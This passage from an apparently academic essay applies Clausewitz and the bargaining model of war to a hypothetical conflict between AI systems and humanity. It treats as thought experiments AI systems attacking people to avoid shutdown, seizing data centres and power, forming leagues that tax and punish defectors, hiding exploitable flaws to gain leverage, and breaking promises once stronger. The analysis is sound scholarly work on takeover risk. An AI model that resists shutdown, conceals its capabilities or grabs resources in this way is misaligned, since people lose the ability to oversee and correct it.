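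Bassford's definition of policy also suggests that an AI system can have a political purpose. In the extracts on Zenpundit, he calls policy "a conscious effort by one entity" to use its power for a purpose, which may be only its own survival. He also warns against confusing rationality with wisdom. The word "conscious" could rule out AI systems, but he probably means "deliberate". He says that each side's policy comes out of political struggles within that side, so the "entity" is usually a group, and groups aren't conscious in the ordinary sense.

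If policy is simply a directing intelligence, almost any end can count as a political purpose, even passing a test, provided that someone else's will stands in the way. That breadth is a reason to doubt the definition. A bank robber also directs violence towards an end beyond it, against an opponent who won't cooperate, and nobody thinks he is at war with the bank. If anything excludes him, it is the condition that a belligerent must be a collective. Clausewitz's phrase imagines a mind for a state, which doesn't imply that anything with a mind counts as a state. An AI system could therefore have the right kind of purpose and still not be the kind of thing that can wage war.

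Herberg-Rothe cautions that Clausewitz introduced the personified state to show that policy governs both limited and unlimited wars, and that what he meant by "intelligence" there is not entirely clear. Resting a definition of policy on one simile would be rash. But the remark about a guiding intelligence in section 23 supports the same view, and Wille reaches it without relying on either passage.

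### A freely chosen purpose

Compagnoni argues that war requires more than a directing intelligence. He ties intention to consciousness, and says that if an AI system becomes violent without a freely chosen purpose, the result is "an unnatural disaster" rather than war. On that view, the people in its path would have no enemy, though they could flee or try to contain it as they would a flood.

He is not sure that an AI system would ever have the right kind of purpose. Human motives come from biological needs, which our emotions connect to behaviour, and a system without a body might not distinguish itself from the rest of the world or care what happened to it. He is willing to assume only one motive, self-defence, based on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's suggestion that free will develops out of a "strong primitive defense mechanism" against compulsion. If so, a conscious AI system would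 at least try to protect itself.

Compagnoni also treats an AI system that "goes rogue" as one that lacks a freely chosen purpose, but a rogue AI may have escaped human control because it had a purpose of its own.

In the passage on the trinity in Book 1, chapter 1, Clausewitz writes that probability and chance make war "a free activity of the soul", but he says nothing about freedom when he turns to policy. He chose hostile intention as the mark of war because it was the most general motive, and he thought that even the wildest hatred, "bordering on mere instinct", involved it. An intention that can accompany near-instinctive hatred doesn't sound like the product of free reflection.

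Some scholarship supports Compagnoni. Wille cites an earlier Clausewitz scholar, Kessel, who held that the conditions of an age shape political will but never remove its freedom to decide. How much this helps Compagnoni depends on what "freedom" means.

If an end is free only when nobody else imposed it, the condition excludes many human belligerents. Because Napoleon dominated Prussia, it lent him its corps in 1812, but doing so was still a policy, and the corps went to war. A country under invasion doesn't choose to need defending. People raised to believe that God promised them a piece of land didn't choose that belief, but we still call it war when they fight for the land.

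Freedom could also mean that a belligerent can give up its end when the sacrifice becomes too great. Clausewitz does seem to need that. He says that the less a belligerent values its political object, the more readily it will abandon it, and that the object is "no despotic lawgiver" and has to adapt to the means available. If a belligerent could never make that adjustment, its purpose would not limit its effort, and that limit is most of what policy contributes to war in his account. But an AI agent could have this freedom without being conscious. It would only need to compare the losses and effort of fighting with what it might gain, and stop when they outweighed the gain.

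Compagnoni could reply that Clausewitz never mentioned consciousness because every belligerent he knew of had it. A state has no mind, but the people who run it do, so somebody always holds the state's aims. An AI system might fight with nobody inside it who wants anything. This is probably the best defence of his condition, and I can't find anything in *On War* that refutes it.

It does rest on a claim about minds that Clausewitz never made, however.

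The condition would also be of little use to a commander. Clausewitz says that a statesman's or general's first and most decisive judgement is what kind of war he is entering. Suppose that two AI systems attack the same country in the same way and respond identically to threats and offers, but only one of them is conscious. By Compagnoni's standard, the conscious system's attack is a war and the other is a disaster, but a general could not tell them apart and would have no reason to fight them differently.

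### Would AI systems need a government?

An AI system with a suitable purpose might still not qualify as a belligerent because it had no community behind it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein considers a version of this objection, that AI systems without a government could not coordinate well enough to threaten humanity. Goldstein, who analyses war as a failure of bargaining, answers that they might form a government and that they could fight without one.

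He imagines the government developing in stages. AI systems that work for companies might begin with small joint actions such as strikes. They could then pool resources for common benefits, such as research into AI capabilities, and adopt rules for combining their preferences into decisions. Next, they would protect each other with AI police forces that they paid for themselves and that might grow strong enough to resist a small state. After that, they could levy and enforce taxes. Online polls and cryptocurrencies would let them do much of this without human institutions, and they could punish defectors with cyberattacks. Very large AI corporations might reach a similar position by another route.

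Goldstein also notes that most wars today are civil wars, and he thinks AI systems could fight one without having a state. They might exist inside human countries with fewer rights than people have, like one of two ethnic groups in the same country, and rebel. Even poorly coordinated systems might manage a guerrilla war, and a country with weak political institutions would be especially vulnerable. If they won, they might found their own state.

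Goldstein defines war broadly, as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict in which the parties fight for some goal. The AI side can be a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents or a union of different ones. Clausewitz's examples of feudal lords and migrating peoples support Goldstein on the question of government, but not on the single agent, because policy in Book 8 represents the interests of a community.

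The stages are guesswork, but AI systems that need voting rules and taxes, unlike a lone system, would have different interests to reconcile. Clausewitz treats reconciling such interests as the task of policy.

Goldstein's civil war scenario also weakens the argument that only humans can have politics. If AI systems had gone on strike, bargained with governments and won some legal protection before they rebelled, they would have had political dealings with people for years. It would be odd to call their rebellion unpolitical only because they were not human.

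### Four invented cases

Particular cases make the disagreements easier to see:

- A state orders its AI agents to close a strait to foreign ships until further notice. The state then collapses and nobody inherits its quarrels, but the agents go on sinking ships.
- An AI system discovers that its owners plan to shut it down, and attacks the people who could do so. It wants nothing else and would stop if they left it running.
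- An AI system wants as much computing power as it can get. It seizes data centres and power stations and fights anyone who tries to take them back.
- Several AI systems with different goals form a league. They vote on what to demand from a human government, and attack when the government refuses.

| Case | Does a human community have this purpose? | Does an intelligence direct the fighting towards an end? | Did a conscious agent choose the end freely? |
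|---|---|---|---|
| Agents of a vanished state | One did, but it no longer exists | Doubtful, since nobody can revise the end | No |
| AI avoiding shutdown | No | Yes | Only if it is conscious, and doubtful even then |
| AI seeking computing power | No | Yes, if it stops fighting when fighting doesn't pay | No, if it cannot give up its goal |
| League of AI systems | No, unless a community need not be human | Yes | Only if its members are conscious |

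Humans set the purpose of the agents in the strait, so the agents are not an independent AI belligerent, and their case gets unusual results. Someone who thinks politics must be human will find it the most political of the four, while someone who looks for a directing intelligence will find it the least political.

Clausewitz says that if war pushed policy aside as soon as it began, it would resemble a mine, which can explode only in the direction that someone prepared beforehand. He calls this idea "radically false" as an account of real wars, because an intelligence can steer them while they last. The blockade of the strait is very like the kind of war he rejects. The agents can choose which ship to sink, but nobody can decide that the blockade is no longer worthwhile or accept terms for ending it. Strachan argues in The American Interest that policy has to change along with the military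 situation, and in the strait it can't. The blockade seems more like a minefield left over from an old war than like a new war. That would change if the agents began to decide for themselves what the blockade was for.

A system that fights to stay switched on has a very modest purpose, but Clausewitz's theory allows for modest purposes. Wille points to Clausewitz's idea of pure resistance, a defence with no positive aim, in which the defender tries only to destroy enough of the attacker's forces to make him give up. Survival can also be a large purpose. Strachan quotes a declaration from February 1812 in which Clausewitz says that a people must defend the dignity and liberty of its existence to the last drop of its blood, and concludes that policy could demand a fight almost to extinction. The comparison is imperfect, because Clausewitz cared about dignity and liberty, and thought that even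 a people that lost them honourably would be reborn. A system that wants only to keep running has no such cause, but Bassford's definition of policy doesn't require one.

Self-defence is the one motive Compagnoni expects a conscious AI system to have. But he traces it to a primitive mechanism, so it hardly looks like the free choice his condition requires.

Goldstein gives a reason to take the pursuit of computing power seriously as a policy, though it may seem too mechanical to be one. On this account, power and resources help with almost any goal, so AI systems with quite different goals could all come into conflict with people over them. The system in this case can't give up its goal, but it can give up a particular war if it expects to gain more by trading or waiting. As long as it decides whether to fight in this way, its purpose governs the fighting much as Clausewitz requires.

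A government that wants a province can stop once it has the province, but an AI system that can never have enough would be restrained only by what it stood to lose by fighting. Clausewitz would probably have found that alarming, but he accepted that wars range up to extermination and insisted that the fiercest wars are as political as the mildest.

The league is the easiest case to call political. Its members have different interests and a way of reconciling them, and they make a demand that the government can grant or refuse. Anyone who excludes them because they aren't human has to rely on a phrase that Clausewitz used to separate war from the arts and sciences. Excluding them because they aren't conscious would add a test that he never set and that nobody could apply while the league was attacking.

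## Would a war between AI and humanity follow the logic of human wars?

A government that receives a demand from a league of AI systems can offer part of what they want instead of giving in or fighting. Both sides have a reason to look for terms, because each would lose something in a war. This observation is the basis of what political scientists call the bargaining model of war. Goldstein applies the model to AI and humanity in a July 2025 article in *AI and Society*. He thinks that people who worry about AI systems with hostile goals have overlooked how rarely a conflict of goals leads to war. He still sees a serious risk of war, because some of the things that help human enemies reach a settlement could be missing between AI and humanity.

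### Why enemies usually settle

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight. Fighting takes lives and money, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever terms the war ends on. This is true even if each side expected to gain more than it lost, so that expectation isn't enough to explain a war. An explanation also has to show what stopped the two sides from reaching such an agreement or trusting it.

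Suppose AI systems and humanity are competing for a prize worth 1, such as the world's computing power. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize and each side loses 0.1 to the fighting. The AI side has a 0.3 chance of winning, so war is worth 0.3 minus 0.1 to it, and it will accept any share above 0.2. Humanity has a 0.7 chance, so war is worth 0.6 to it, and it will concede up to 0.4. Any division that gives the AI side between 0.2 and 0.4 leaves both better off than fighting would. The width of this interval, called the bargaining range, equals the two sides' losses from fighting added together, so larger losses leave more room for a deal.

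It makes no difference how the prize is divided at the start. In the lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) proves that at most one side can prefer war to the existing division. If the AI systems had only 0.05 of the prize, they would rather fight than keep that share, but humanity would rather give them another 0.2 than fight. Even a side certain to lose has bargaining power, because it can inflict losses on its enemy.

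Goldstein defines the costs slightly differently, as the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys. If a war destroyed a fifth of the prize, the range would run from 0.24 to 0.44, but the reasoning would be the same.

Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that the sides can divide the prize, and that neither side prefers an even chance of everything to a certain half. He thinks few leaders have been willing to gamble this way, with Hitler as a possible exception. We can be less confident about AI systems, because a system whose goal required the entire prize might see no value in half of it and so reject divisions that almost any government would accept.

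Such a system could still draw lots with humanity, giving each side the same chance of winning as it would have in a war and sparing both the losses of fighting. Fearon mentions Mafia families that have shared out construction contracts by lottery. But the loser would have to honour the result. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues on similar grounds that when two sides fight over something they can't divide, the real obstacle to a settlement is that neither can trust the other's promise.

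### The AI systems in question

Besides defining war broadly, Goldstein assumes that the AI systems that might wage it have goals that conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. Strategic reasoning means predicting what other agents will decide and planning around it. The assumption about power excludes systems too weak to be a threat and systems so strong that they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants.

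These assumptions already contain much of what Clausewitz's theory requires. Conflicting goals produce opposed wills, an agent that plans around its opponent's decisions comes close to reciprocity, and Goldstein's definition of war includes violence and a purpose. The bargaining model therefore shows what might happen if AI systems met those conditions, but it can't be evidence that they would. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have met them, since they hardly thought about the company they were attacking.

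Goldstein also assumes that both sides mostly act rationally. He calls his analysis a worst case because he is looking for wars that could break out even if nobody blundered.

### Disagreement about who would win

In the example, both sides knew that the AI systems had a 0.3 chance of victory. If the AI systems put their chance at 0.6 while humanity still put it at 0.3, the AI systems would demand at least 0.5 and humanity would concede at most 0.4. No deal would satisfy both, even though each would be willing to compromise.

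Disagreement rules out a deal only when the two estimates differ by more than the combined cost of war. Here they differ by 0.3, and the combined cost is 0.2. Had the AI systems put their chance at 0.45, they would have settled for 0.35, and a deal would have been possible. Slantchev derives a general condition of this kind, in which the two sides have to be more optimistic before they fight if the war would cost more.

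Goldstein gives many reasons why the outcome of a war with AI systems would be hard to predict. Developers measure AI systems with tests, but nobody knows how to estimate a system's chance of winning a war from its score on a multiple-choice test. AI systems and humans have never fought a war, so there is no record to learn from. Biological weapons might not harm AI systems, and much of the fighting could be over information and networks instead of territory. Training produces strategies that the developers did not write and do not fully understand, and a system that behaves predictably in testing may behave differently in a new setting.

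Goldstein recognises that none of this is enough on its own, because two sides that are equally uncertain could agree on the odds. He therefore adds three reasons to expect disagreement. AI systems may analyse evidence differently from people, people may be overconfident, and both sides have reasons to bluff.

The suggestion that the two sides might analyse evidence differently fits badly with Goldstein's assumption that both are rational. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that two fully rational agents with the same information would reach the same estimate. If they don't, at least one of them has reached the limits of its reasoning. This may well happen. Fearon suspects that limited reasoning causes more disagreements about military strength than secret information does. He also knows of no clear case in which leaders took an enemy's firmness in a crisis as a sign that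 their own side was less likely to win. But a war that began this way would involve a mistake, so it would not belong to the worst case that Goldstein set out to describe.

Goldstein expects many people to be overconfident, to go on treating AI systems as docile tools and to regard victory over them as certain. He says the bargaining model is difficult to apply to people who think like this. The model still applies to people who are merely sure of winning, since they would concede up to 0.1 to avoid wartime losses. AI systems that expected 0.2 from fighting would reject that offer, so the model would predict war. The model is harder to apply to people who don't believe they have an opponent, because they won't make an offer at all.

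Bluffing is the reason closest to Fearon's own explanation. Two governments that disagree about their strength could compare what they know, but each wants good terms and so has a motive to mislead the other. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning made little impression, because the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and a government that had no intention of fighting would have said the same thing.

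A strong side may also hide its strength. In Slantchev's example, China secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea in 1950, marching them at night. The Americans looked for signs that China would intervene, found none and invaded the North. If the Chinese had shown their army, they might have deterred the invasion, but they might instead have exposed troops without air cover to American bombers.

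An AI system could easily be in China's position. If it could shut down a country's electricity through an unknown software flaw, it could prove this convincingly only by revealing the flaw, which engineers would then repair. Military hardware is easier to display, since an enemy who has counted a country's tanks still has to face them. Of the reasons for disagreement, this need for secrecy seems the most likely to apply to AI systems, and it doesn't require either side to be foolish.

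Disagreements about strength tend to shrink once a war begins. In Slantchev's account, each side learns from battles how strong the other is, until their expectations are close enough for a settlement. Powell points out that this makes long wars hard to explain, because after a few years the two sides usually know each other's abilities well.

### Promises that a stronger AI would not keep

A war can also begin when both sides agree on everything, if their relative power is about to change. In a simple example, there are two periods of equal length, with a prize of 1 in each. The AI side's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and 0.9 in the second, and a war in the first period decides who gets both prizes.

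If humanity fights at once, it has a 0.7 chance of winning prizes worth 2 and loses 0.1 by fighting, so it expects 1.3. If it keeps the peace, the AI side can give it at most the whole first prize, worth 1. In the second period, the AI side would expect 0.8 from a war and would not settle for less, so humanity would get at most 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2, so humanity attacks first.

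Both sides would prefer to war a deal that gave humanity 0.7 of each prize. Humanity would receive 1.4 in total, and the AI side would receive 0.6, more than the 0.5 it could expect from a war in the first period. The AI side would promise this today. In the second period, however, the deal would entitle it to only 0.3 when it could get at least 0.8, and nobody could make it keep its word. This commitment problem can arise without malice or misunderstanding. Fearon makes the general point that a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, and that it may not expect the rising state to attack it at all.

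Goldstein expects AI systems to grow more powerful for three reasons. More data and computing power make them more accurate at a fairly predictable rate, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and they may come to improve themselves, with each improvement speeding up the next. He compares the situation to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from acquiring a weapon that would change the balance of power.

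Sudden growth in the AI side's power is more dangerous than gradual growth. If its chance of winning rose only to 0.7 in the second period, peace could be worth as much as 1.4 to humanity, which would have no need to attack. Humanity would gain by attacking only if that chance rose above 0.8. Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several commitment problems that other scholars had treated separately, so Goldstein has good support for making such shifts central.

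History gives some reason to doubt that a power shift alone would cause a war. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power, which made them more willing to risk war. But Fearon notes that they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks fear of a rival's growth usually combines with other causes, such as secrecy about who is willing to fight.

The example also treats humanity as a single player. Goldstein deliberately leaves out competition between interest groups within a country, but it could matter a great deal here. Companies that sell AI systems profit from the growth that would alarm everyone else, and a government might want more capable AI systems because a rival government had them. Humanity could therefore miss the moment when attacking made sense. That would prevent this war, but it might leave humanity with the bad peace that attacking would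 have avoided.

Some bargains would themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few small islands he wanted for the defence of Leningrad. Fearon says this was partly because the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. Goldstein expects similar disputes over whether AI systems may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off switch. He thinks there is no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because even limited improvement shifts some power.

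That is too pessimistic, because a limited shift can be safe. In the example, peace survives any rise in the AI side's chance up to 0.8. Fearon adds that a dispute over strategic territory leads to war only when even the smallest possible concession would cause a large jump in one side's chances. Humanity would not face that choice if AI systems improved in small steps and someone checked each one. An off-switch is harder to divide, since a system that people can turn off at will has little left to bargain with.

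AI systems that expected a preventive attack might strike first. Fearon illustrates this kind of incentive with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The danger depends on how much striking first helps. Suppose the AI side would have a 0.5 chance of winning if it struck first and a 0.2 chance if humanity did, and that each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting. The AI side would then want at least 0.4 of the prize to hold back, but humanity would concede no more than 0.3.

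Fearon doubts that this alone has started many wars, because governments had usually lived at peace with the same weapons for some time beforehand. That argument would be less reassuring if one side's weapons were software that changed every few months.

### Missing limits on a war

Goldstein's remaining cause of war is really a cause of escalation. The idea comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who noticed that people can often coordinate without talking if one option stands out. When people are asked to name the same positive number without consulting each other, they tend to choose 1. Schelling called such options focal points, and he thought enemies use them to keep wars limited. A coastline, a national border, or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons gives both sides an obvious place to stop.

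Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one chooses total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Each side therefore does best to choose the kind of war it expects the other to choose.

AI systems might lack most of the things that help human enemies form that expectation. They may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own. The usual distinction between conventional, biological and nuclear weapons may mean little to them. Their data centres may be in human cities, and so be hard to attack without killing many people.

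Fearon doubts that two states would fail in a game like this, because they could talk to each other. The same objection applies to AI systems and people, who already communicate in human languages. A more serious problem is that the game assumes an AI system would gain from mutual restraint. A system with no civilians of its own has nothing to protect by sparing anyone else's. It would understand the limit but have no reason to observe it, and talking would not change that.

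Clausewitz, by contrast, argued that a belligerent's purpose limits a war. AI systems fighting to capture a city's data centres would have a reason not to destroy the city, even if people had nothing comparable to spare in return, but systems fighting only to remove a threat would have no such reason. Schelling's conventions can restrain a war beyond what its purpose requires, so their absence would still be a loss.

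### Goldstein's remedies

To reduce disagreement about who would win, Goldstein proposes better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, war games, and AI systems that analyse evidence as people do. These measures address ignorance, but in the two-period example humanity attacks because it knows exactly how strong the AI side will become. Better tests could therefore remove one cause of war but also reveal that the AI side will grow stronger, which would give humanity a reason to attack early.

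In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain was unsure at first what Hitler wanted and made concessions to him. As it learned more, it concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy him. People who came to understand an AI system's goals might draw the same conclusion.

Goldstein would counter power shifts by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. The AI side might welcome a limit because, as Fearon notes, a rising state can gain by giving up some of its new strength if that saves it from an attack. In the example, the AI side expects 0.5 if humanity attacks today. If a limit reliably held its later chance of winning to 0.75, it could offer humanity enough to keep the peace and still have as much as 0.7 for itself.

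The limit would be hard to enforce reliably. Someone would have to police it for as long as it lasted, and Goldstein himself expects AI systems to want to improve, so a ban on self-improvement could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent.

Policing also costs money. Powell describes a cause of war that is not among Goldstein's three, in which a state fights because removing a threat would cost less than deterring it forever. In the one-period example, fighting costs the two sides 0.2 between them. If guarding against each other cost more than that, and a victory would end the need for it, no division of the prize would make peace better than war for both sides.

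Goldstein proposes limiting war by making AI systems more like people. Developers could keep civilian and military systems clearly separate, or give AI systems bodies so that they had "literal skin in the game". Governments could publish price lists that matched each human city with a specific computer cluster, an idea he adapts from the physicist Leo Szilard. This would answer the objection about motive by giving the AI systems something to lose. He also suggests giving them a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that the two sides could argue about its borders.

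But territory is also a source of power, and the Finns had good reason to be careful with theirs. The border also would not contain the AI systems if they kept copies of themselves on computers elsewhere.

He also proposes building AI systems with very different designs, so that they would struggle to act together against people. This could make an uprising less likely to succeed, but it would also make peace harder to negotiate, because AI systems that can't act together can't promise that all of them will keep an agreement.

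Trade is a more promising remedy. Goldstein would let AI systems own property and make contracts, so that both sides had more to lose from a war. If lost trade raised humanity's cost of fighting from 0.1 to 0.3 in the two-period example, an immediate attack would be worth 1.1 to humanity, less than the 1.2 it might get from peace. But trade would also make AI systems richer, and they could use the money to become more powerful. Whether trade prevented war would depend on which effect was larger.

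Lastly, Goldstein cites the finding that democracies almost never fight each other, and proposes that AI systems take part in human democracies or have a democratic state of their own. All the evidence for the finding comes from human countries, and whether it applies to AI depends on why democracies don't fight each other. Johnson (2026), in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?*, reports one explanation, that a free press and public protest make it hard for a democracy to fake its willingness to fight. AI voters would make faking harder only if people could follow their debates, which might be over in seconds.

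### How much of Clausewitz is in the model?

Scholars who use the bargaining model often see themselves as working in Clausewitz's tradition. Slantchev opens his lecture with Clausewitz's warning that nobody in his senses starts a war without knowing what he wants to achieve and how he means to fight. Slantchev describes war as simultaneous fighting and bargaining between political communities. Reiter (2004), in *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War*, describes the model as treating the beginning, conduct and end of a war as parts of one bargaining process. Clausewitz meant something very similar when he wrote that governments at war continue to deal with one another by other means.

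The model also fits Clausewitz's view that a belligerent gives up its object when the sacrifice becomes too great. The AI side in the example will settle for 0.2 because it expects no more from fighting. An AI system that bargained this way would let its purpose govern its use of force, as Clausewitz thought policy should govern war.

Fearon and Slantchev largely leave passion, one of the three tendencies in Clausewitz's trinity, out of their models of war. Fearon accepts that leaders can be irrational and that they may start wars whose burdens fall on other people, but he sets both possibilities aside. He also assumes that states do not enjoy fighting for its own sake. Slantchev includes emotion in his description of war and counts nationalism and racism among the sources of overconfidence, but his equations do not include emotion for either side.

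Passion has a role in the further causes of war that Goldstein discusses after his main three. People might panic as AI systems rose in status, much as ethnic groups have turned on neighbours they once lived with peacefully. Leaders might blame AI systems for lost jobs and start a war as a distraction, as some scholars think Argentina did over the Falklands in 1982. These causes look much like the hostile passion that Clausewitz associated chiefly with the people, and neither is a failure of bargaining between two rational sides.

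In such a war, the passion might all be on the human side. If AI systems have no feelings, the bargaining model could describe them better than it describes any government, while the humans fighting them would behave as people do in other wars. Clausewitz expected the balance among the three parts of his trinity to vary, but he did not consider a war in which one side lacked one of them.

The model includes chance only as a number. Fearon cites Clausewitz as a classic authority for the idea that war is a gamble, then represents the whole war as a single lottery. A lottery leaves no room for the courage and talent that Clausewitz associated with chance. Military Strategy Magazine emphasises that the fighting influences what the belligerents want in Clausewitz's account of real war. Later versions of the model, such as Slantchev's, come closer to Clausewitz by letting the two sides learn from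 each battle. But they learn how much of the prize they can get, and their desire for it stays the same.

Fearon has a good defence for these omissions. He wants to know how rational states could end up at war, so that scholars can then judge how much irrationality adds. Clausewitz similarly began with war in the abstract, but he then turned to real wars, and he thought that a theory which left out any part of the trinity was useless. Vietnam, the war that sent American officers back to Clausewitz, is also a disputed case for the bargaining model. Johnson reports that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, believed he was applying the model when he sent the communists signals that he intended as threats. The political scientist John Garofano argues that the model does not explain how the war escalated.

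Some human wars fit the model badly. A leader who loves to gamble breaks one of its assumptions, and a people that fights from pure hatred breaks another, yet Clausewitz called even such fights wars. The model also fits some contests well that are not wars. Fearon says his argument about secret information exactly parallels research on why people go to court instead of settling, and Johnson uses the purchase of a used car to explain most of the model. Litigants bluff, misjudge their chances and spend heavily to reach a result they could have agreed on beforehand, but they don't use force. Similarly, a single AI system with no community behind it could bargain with humanity exactly as Fearon describes and fight when the bargaining failed, yet still not be the kind of collective that Clausewitz's account of policy seems to require.

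## When would violence between AI and humans not be war?

Bargaining between AI systems and people makes sense only if each side has a reason to care what the other will do. An AI system might have no such reason. It might be too powerful for human resistance to matter, want nothing that living people could give it, or take control without anyone resisting. Clausewitz defined war as an attempt to compel an opponent, and it is doubtful whether the AI system compels anyone in these situations.

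### Ants, apes and cats

Goldstein writes that strategic models of conflict "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the losses from conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. This is true only of the human's losses, since the ants lose their nest. With so large a gap, the human has no reason to bargain because he can get everything he wants by walking on.

A fight can be a war even if the stronger side has no reason to bargain. Clausewitz never says that the sides must be of similar strength. He says in Book 1 that a belligerent should match its effort to the enemy's power of resistance, which is the product of the enemy's means and strength of will, so a small effort will do against a weak enemy. But he also says that war is a collision between two hostile bodies and not "the action of a living power upon an inanimate mass". Each side has to try to disarm the other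 because an enemy who is not yet beaten may still win. Someone who treads on an anthill has no such worry because, although ants are alive and some will bite, nothing they do affects where the person walks.

Compagnoni similarly concludes, but for a different reason, that AGIs will not have wars with us, just as "we do not wage wars on apes or cats". He regards war as a social institution that depends on shared understanding. He thinks people might be unable to follow a super-intelligent being's thoughts and might not even agree with it on what counts as violence.

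This seems a weaker argument than Goldstein's. Clausewitz expected belligerents to guess at each other's plans and act on the probabilities. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, says that an attacker who wants to coerce someone must make clear what it wants and that complying will prevent harm. People could understand an order to shut down a power station without knowing why an AI system had given it. Compagnoni also imagines an AGI that values itself so highly that it perceives any human activity as hostile and lives in constant fear. Few people fear cats in this way, and an AI system that feared people would be treating them as opponents, even if they barely understood it.

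Some scholars deny that people are at peace with animals. In *The War Against Animals* (2015), Dinesh Wadiwel argues that slaughter, hunting, culling and laboratory experiments are literally war. Drawing on Clausewitz, he defines war as organised mass violence aimed at total domination, and he does not require two armed opponents who both intend to fight. In a review of the book, Armstrong says he was sceptical at first but came to accept the claim as literally true. He points out that people have often waged war on those who were not fighting, by siege, blanket bombing and genocide.

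*The war against nonhuman animals* likewise interprets Clausewitz's aim of war as complete domination of the opponent. Clausewitz did say that the aim, in theory, is to disarm the enemy, but he immediately added that this applies to both sides, so each is trying to disarm the other.

Wadiwel treats animals as active resisters. A chicken struggles as a worker pushes it into a shackle, and a cow hesitates before entering the killing chute. The industry keeps changing its methods to suppress this resistance, and the supposedly humane methods are the ones that give animals the least chance to struggle. The industry is therefore adapting to the animals, which makes the relationship more reciprocal than one might expect. But a cow that hesitates is soon killed, and herds don't plan future resistance. Armstrong mentions a fictional exception, the whale in *Moby-Dick*, which may be a knowing and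 deliberate combatant. He thinks its story may fit the traditional model of warfare better than it fits Wadiwel's.

Under Wadiwel's definition, a slaughterhouse is at war with its cattle, so the definition can't distinguish war from slaughter. This would probably not trouble him, because he wants readers to notice the violence in what they call peace. His examples also suggest why Compagnoni's comparison is misleading. Cats and cattle can struggle, but they can't raise an army, send envoys or hide in the hills, as people can even against a far stronger enemy.

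### Very unequal wars

Colonial conquest is a closer comparison. Political scientists in the Correlates of War project have tried to list every war since 1816. They keep a separate list of wars that states fought outside their borders against opponents that were not recognised states. Sarkees (2023) counts 163 of them in *Extra-state Wars (Version 4.0)*. Many began when a state tried to colonise an independent place, and others when a colony rebelled.

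To be on the list, a conflict must include sustained combat between organised forces and kill at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. The weaker side must also put up "effective resistance". It does so if both sides had organised for violence beforehand and were ready to resist. If the weaker side was unprepared, it must kill at least one enemy for every twenty people it loses. The rule is meant to exclude massacres, one-sided killing by states and riots. Sarkees gives the example of soldiers who kill large numbers of disarmed prisoners away from any battle in *The COW Typology of War*.

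These requirements are modest. An unprepared people that lost 2,000 fighters would meet the rule on resistance if it killed 100, and a people organised in advance would not have to kill any particular number. Neither would need a realistic chance of winning. An AI system would therefore have to be far stronger than a colonial army before inequality alone stopped the fight from being a war.

The project's founders, David Singer and Melvin Small, listed only 51 wars of this kind in 1982. The list has since grown, partly because they counted only the battle deaths of recognised states. A war in which an empire killed thousands of people but lost a few hundred soldiers could therefore not appear in the data. AI systems may have no deaths to count, in which case an unprepared humanity could never satisfy the one-in-twenty rule. It would make more sense to measure how far resistance deprives an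 AI system of things it needs, such as computers and power stations.

### The defender starts the war

In Book 6, chapter 7, Clausewitz argues that the idea of war originates with defence. An attacker wants to take possession of something, and fighting is incidental to that, whereas warding off an attack is itself fighting. Strictly speaking, even an invader who brings an army in case he needs to fight has not yet done anything warlike. The defender commits the first act of war by gathering forces and positioning them for a fight. Two chapters earlier, Clausewitz remarks that a conqueror always loves peace, as Napoleon said of himself, because he would rather enter the country unopposed.

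Clausewitz offers this as an abstract analysis for theorists, says it is no use on the battlefield, and doesn't blame the defender. Still, Sarkees applies a similar rule to real cases. If an empire is spreading across a region and the local people suddenly attack it, the project records the local people as the war's initiators.

Suppose an AI system starts building data centres across a farming region and removes whatever is in the way. It is not hostile to the farmers and treats them as obstacles, much like the trees. By Clausewitz's reasoning, this is not yet a war. If the farmers form a militia and blow up the power lines, they start one, even though the AI system wanted only the land.

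It is harder to say whether the farmers' resistance is enough to make the violence a war if the AI system never comes to see them as opponents. Shaw (2009), in *Conceptual and Theoretical Frameworks for Organised Violence*, observes that Clausewitz treats war both as an action by a single collective actor and as a conflict in which each side's actions condition the other's. The farmers can wage war in the first sense because they are using force to make the AI system stop, but a conflict requires an opponent who responds. Clausewitz's chapter on defence supports this stricter sense, since he describes the attacker adapting its methods to the defender's preparations and the defender adapting in turn.

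People also struggle against things that can't respond in this way. A river breaks through levees where they are weakest, but it doesn't anticipate what the engineers will do next. If the AI system repaired its power lines just as it would after a storm, the farmers' struggle would be more like flood defence than war. One of the agents that attacked Hugging Face came close to treating an opponent's action this way when it mistook the company's countermeasure for an outage.

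An AI system could hardly stay so indifferent if the sabotage was working. Unlike storms, saboteurs look for the line with the fewest guards. To stop losing lines, the AI system would have to predict where the farmers would strike next, frighten them into giving up, or hunt them down. It would then be treating them as opponents, whatever it thought of them. If their resistance was too weak to force any of this, it could ignore them indefinitely, and Goldstein's anthill would be a fair comparison.

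### When the attacker wants nothing from its victims

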